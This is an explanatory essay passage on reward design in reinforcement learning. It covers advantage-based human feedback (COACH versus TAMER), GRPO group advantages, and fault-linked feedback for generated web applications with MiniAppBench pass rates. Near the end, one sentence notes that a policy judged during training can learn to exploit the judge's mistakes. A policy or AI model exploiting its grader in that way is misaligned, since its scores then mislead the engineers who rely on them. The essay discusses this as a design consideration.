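People tended to praise a step if they had seen the dog do worse, and to criticize the same step if they hadn't. A reward that depends only on the dog's position and action can't produce both responses.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback is closer to an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 0.5 and the best route 1. A trainer who gives feedback equal to the advantage would respond as follows:

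| What the dog nearly always does | Feedback for the detour | Feedback for the best route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crosses the green squares | +0.5 | +1 |
| Takes the detour | 0 | +0.5 |
| Takes the best route | −0.5 | 0 |

Praise for the best route fades from +1 to 0 as the dog masters it, although the trainer still thinks it is the best. Feedback for the detour changes from praise to criticism. An algorithm that treated this feedback as a reward would lower its estimate of the best route's value just as the dog learned to follow it.

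The workers' feedback doesn't match the table exactly. The advantage of the detour should have been zero for dogs that had always taken it, but the workers gave it −18.3 on average. Dogs that had previously taken the best route should have received the harshest feedback but didn't, although their feedback did not differ significantly from that given to the dogs that had always taken the detour. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but not that people calculate an advantage.

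The researchers also developed COACH, an algorithm that uses a trainer's feedback directly as the advantage in a policy-gradient update. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, an older algorithm that treats feedback as a sample of the reward for an action, the robot learned only the three simplest.

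In another test, praise discouraged the behaviour it was meant to encourage. The robot had received many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw the ball. A single, smaller reward for staying still then lowered TAMER's estimate of that action's value, and the robot started to move. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes an action more likely. However, the trainer in these robot tests had helped to write the paper, so the tests are only a demonstration.

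Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH could learn suboptimal behaviour from three types of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage. They proposed a version that learns in episodes and proved that it converges for all three types.

Rewards from human trainers can't be clearly classed as fixed or changing, because the feedback can change while the goal stays the same. Engineers who see fewer thumbs-up ratings for a chatbot can't tell from the ratings alone whether its answers have become worse or its users expect more.

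### When a correct answer earns nothing

Under GRPO, a program that checks answers by a fixed standard has less effect on the policy as the policy improves, much as a trainer's praise fades. A correct answer always receives a reward of 1, but its advantage depends on the other answers in its group. In a group of four, the advantage is +1.50 if only one answer is correct, +0.50 if three are, and 0 if all four are. If a policy solves a problem in 90% of its attempts, all four answers are correct in 66% of groups (0.9⁴), and the reward produces no update in those groups.

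With graded scores, the effect can even reverse, as it did for the dog's detour. An answer that scores 0.7 has an advantage of +1.39 when the other answers in its group score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the policy improves and the others score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, its advantage falls to −1.31.

Comparing answers within a group can also protect training from a judge whose standards change. If a judge becomes stricter and takes half a point off every answer to a prompt, the group's average also falls by half a point, so the advantages stay the same. This protection fails if the judge becomes stricter only about some answers, or about one criterion such as style.

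The original rewards remain useful for measuring progress. If a program marks 40% of answers correct at step 100 and 70% at step 1,000, engineers can compare the two figures, provided the problems are the same. They can't use GRPO's average advantage for this, because it is zero in every group.

### Feedback that points to the faulty code

A score can rank answers without showing which part of an answer needs to change. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a training environment for web applications developed at the Chinese company Ant Group. The policy receives a request, such as one for a calculator, and writes a complete application. The environment then returns a score and a list of faults, each with the code that probably caused it.

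People set the general guidelines for the rubrics, and a language model uses them to write specific requirements for each request. The environment then inspects the application's source code. An application in the wrong format or with errors in its source code scores 0, and one that would fail when it runs scores 0.1. Any other application scores

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − total penalty for unmet requirements)

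The total penalty is capped at slightly less than 1, so every application that gets this far scores more than 0.2. For example, a calculator whose only fault is a broken "clear" button scores 0.8 if the penalty for that fault is 0.25.

GRPO converts these scores into advantages as usual. The list of faults then determines how strongly the advantage affects each part of the code:

| Part of the code | Advantage of −1 | Advantage of +1 |
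| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly linked to a fault | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| Related to the faulty code | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Everything else | −1.0 | +1.2 |

If the calculator is worse than the others in its group, training discourages the code for the "clear" button three times as strongly as the rest of its code. If it is better, training reinforces all of its code, including the code for the faulty button, but reinforces the working parts slightly more.

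It may seem odd to reinforce faulty code at all, so Jin and colleagues tried discouraging it in every application. The table shows the pass rates on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive web applications, for a 124-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Example applications only | 26.85% |
| Reward of 1 for meeting every requirement, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Graded score | 33.00% |
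| Graded score, with faulty code always discouraged | 37.00% |
| Graded score, with the list of faults used as in the table above | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward brought almost no improvement, probably because few applications met every requirement, so all the applications in many groups got the same score. Grading the applications added 6 points, and using the list of faults added another 8.25. Some of that last gain may have come from larger updates, since the method multiplies parts of the update by a factor between 1 and 3. The improvement was uneven across the benchmark's six categories, and the pass rate for tools fell from 31.58% before reinforcement learning to 24.14% after it.

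This environment blurs the difference between one criterion and several. It combines many requirements into a scalar reward, as Silver and colleagues would recommend, which determines whether training reinforces or discourages an application. But the learner also benefits from information that the total leaves out. This supports part of the argument for vector rewards, although the extra information is about where the faults are rather than how to trade one criterion against another.

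### What remains of the distinction

The most useful part of the distinction between rule and judgement is the question of when people or models exercise their judgement. They can do it before training, when they write tests or choose penalties. They can do it during training, by assessing each new output, or afterwards, by choosing among finished policies:

| Case | Before training | During training | After training |
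| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code trained on tests | Developers decide what to test | A program applies the tests | Maintainers review the code |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | Researchers choose the penalties | A program applies them | A committee selects policies |
| Proof writing | Mathematicians score sample proofs | A model grades new proofs | Mathematicians check the best proofs |
| Virtual dog or robot | The trainer chooses a goal | The trainer reacts to each action | The trainer checks the behaviour |
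| Web applications | People write guidelines for rubrics | A model finds faults and a formula scores them | Researchers run benchmarks |

When people turn their judgement into a program before training, it is easy to apply and inspect, and it treats every output the same way, but it can't account for behaviour that nobody expected. A judge who sees each output during training can, but this gives the policy many chances to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Judgement after training is harder for the policy to exploit, as long as engineers don't repeatedly train on the results, but it comes too late to guide the updates.

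The distinction between fixed and changing rewards is also useful if engineers specify what is changing. Adding a test changes the standard, so they may need to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones. When every answer in a group is correct, each answer's advantage falls to zero, but the standard has not changed and the policy needs harder problems.
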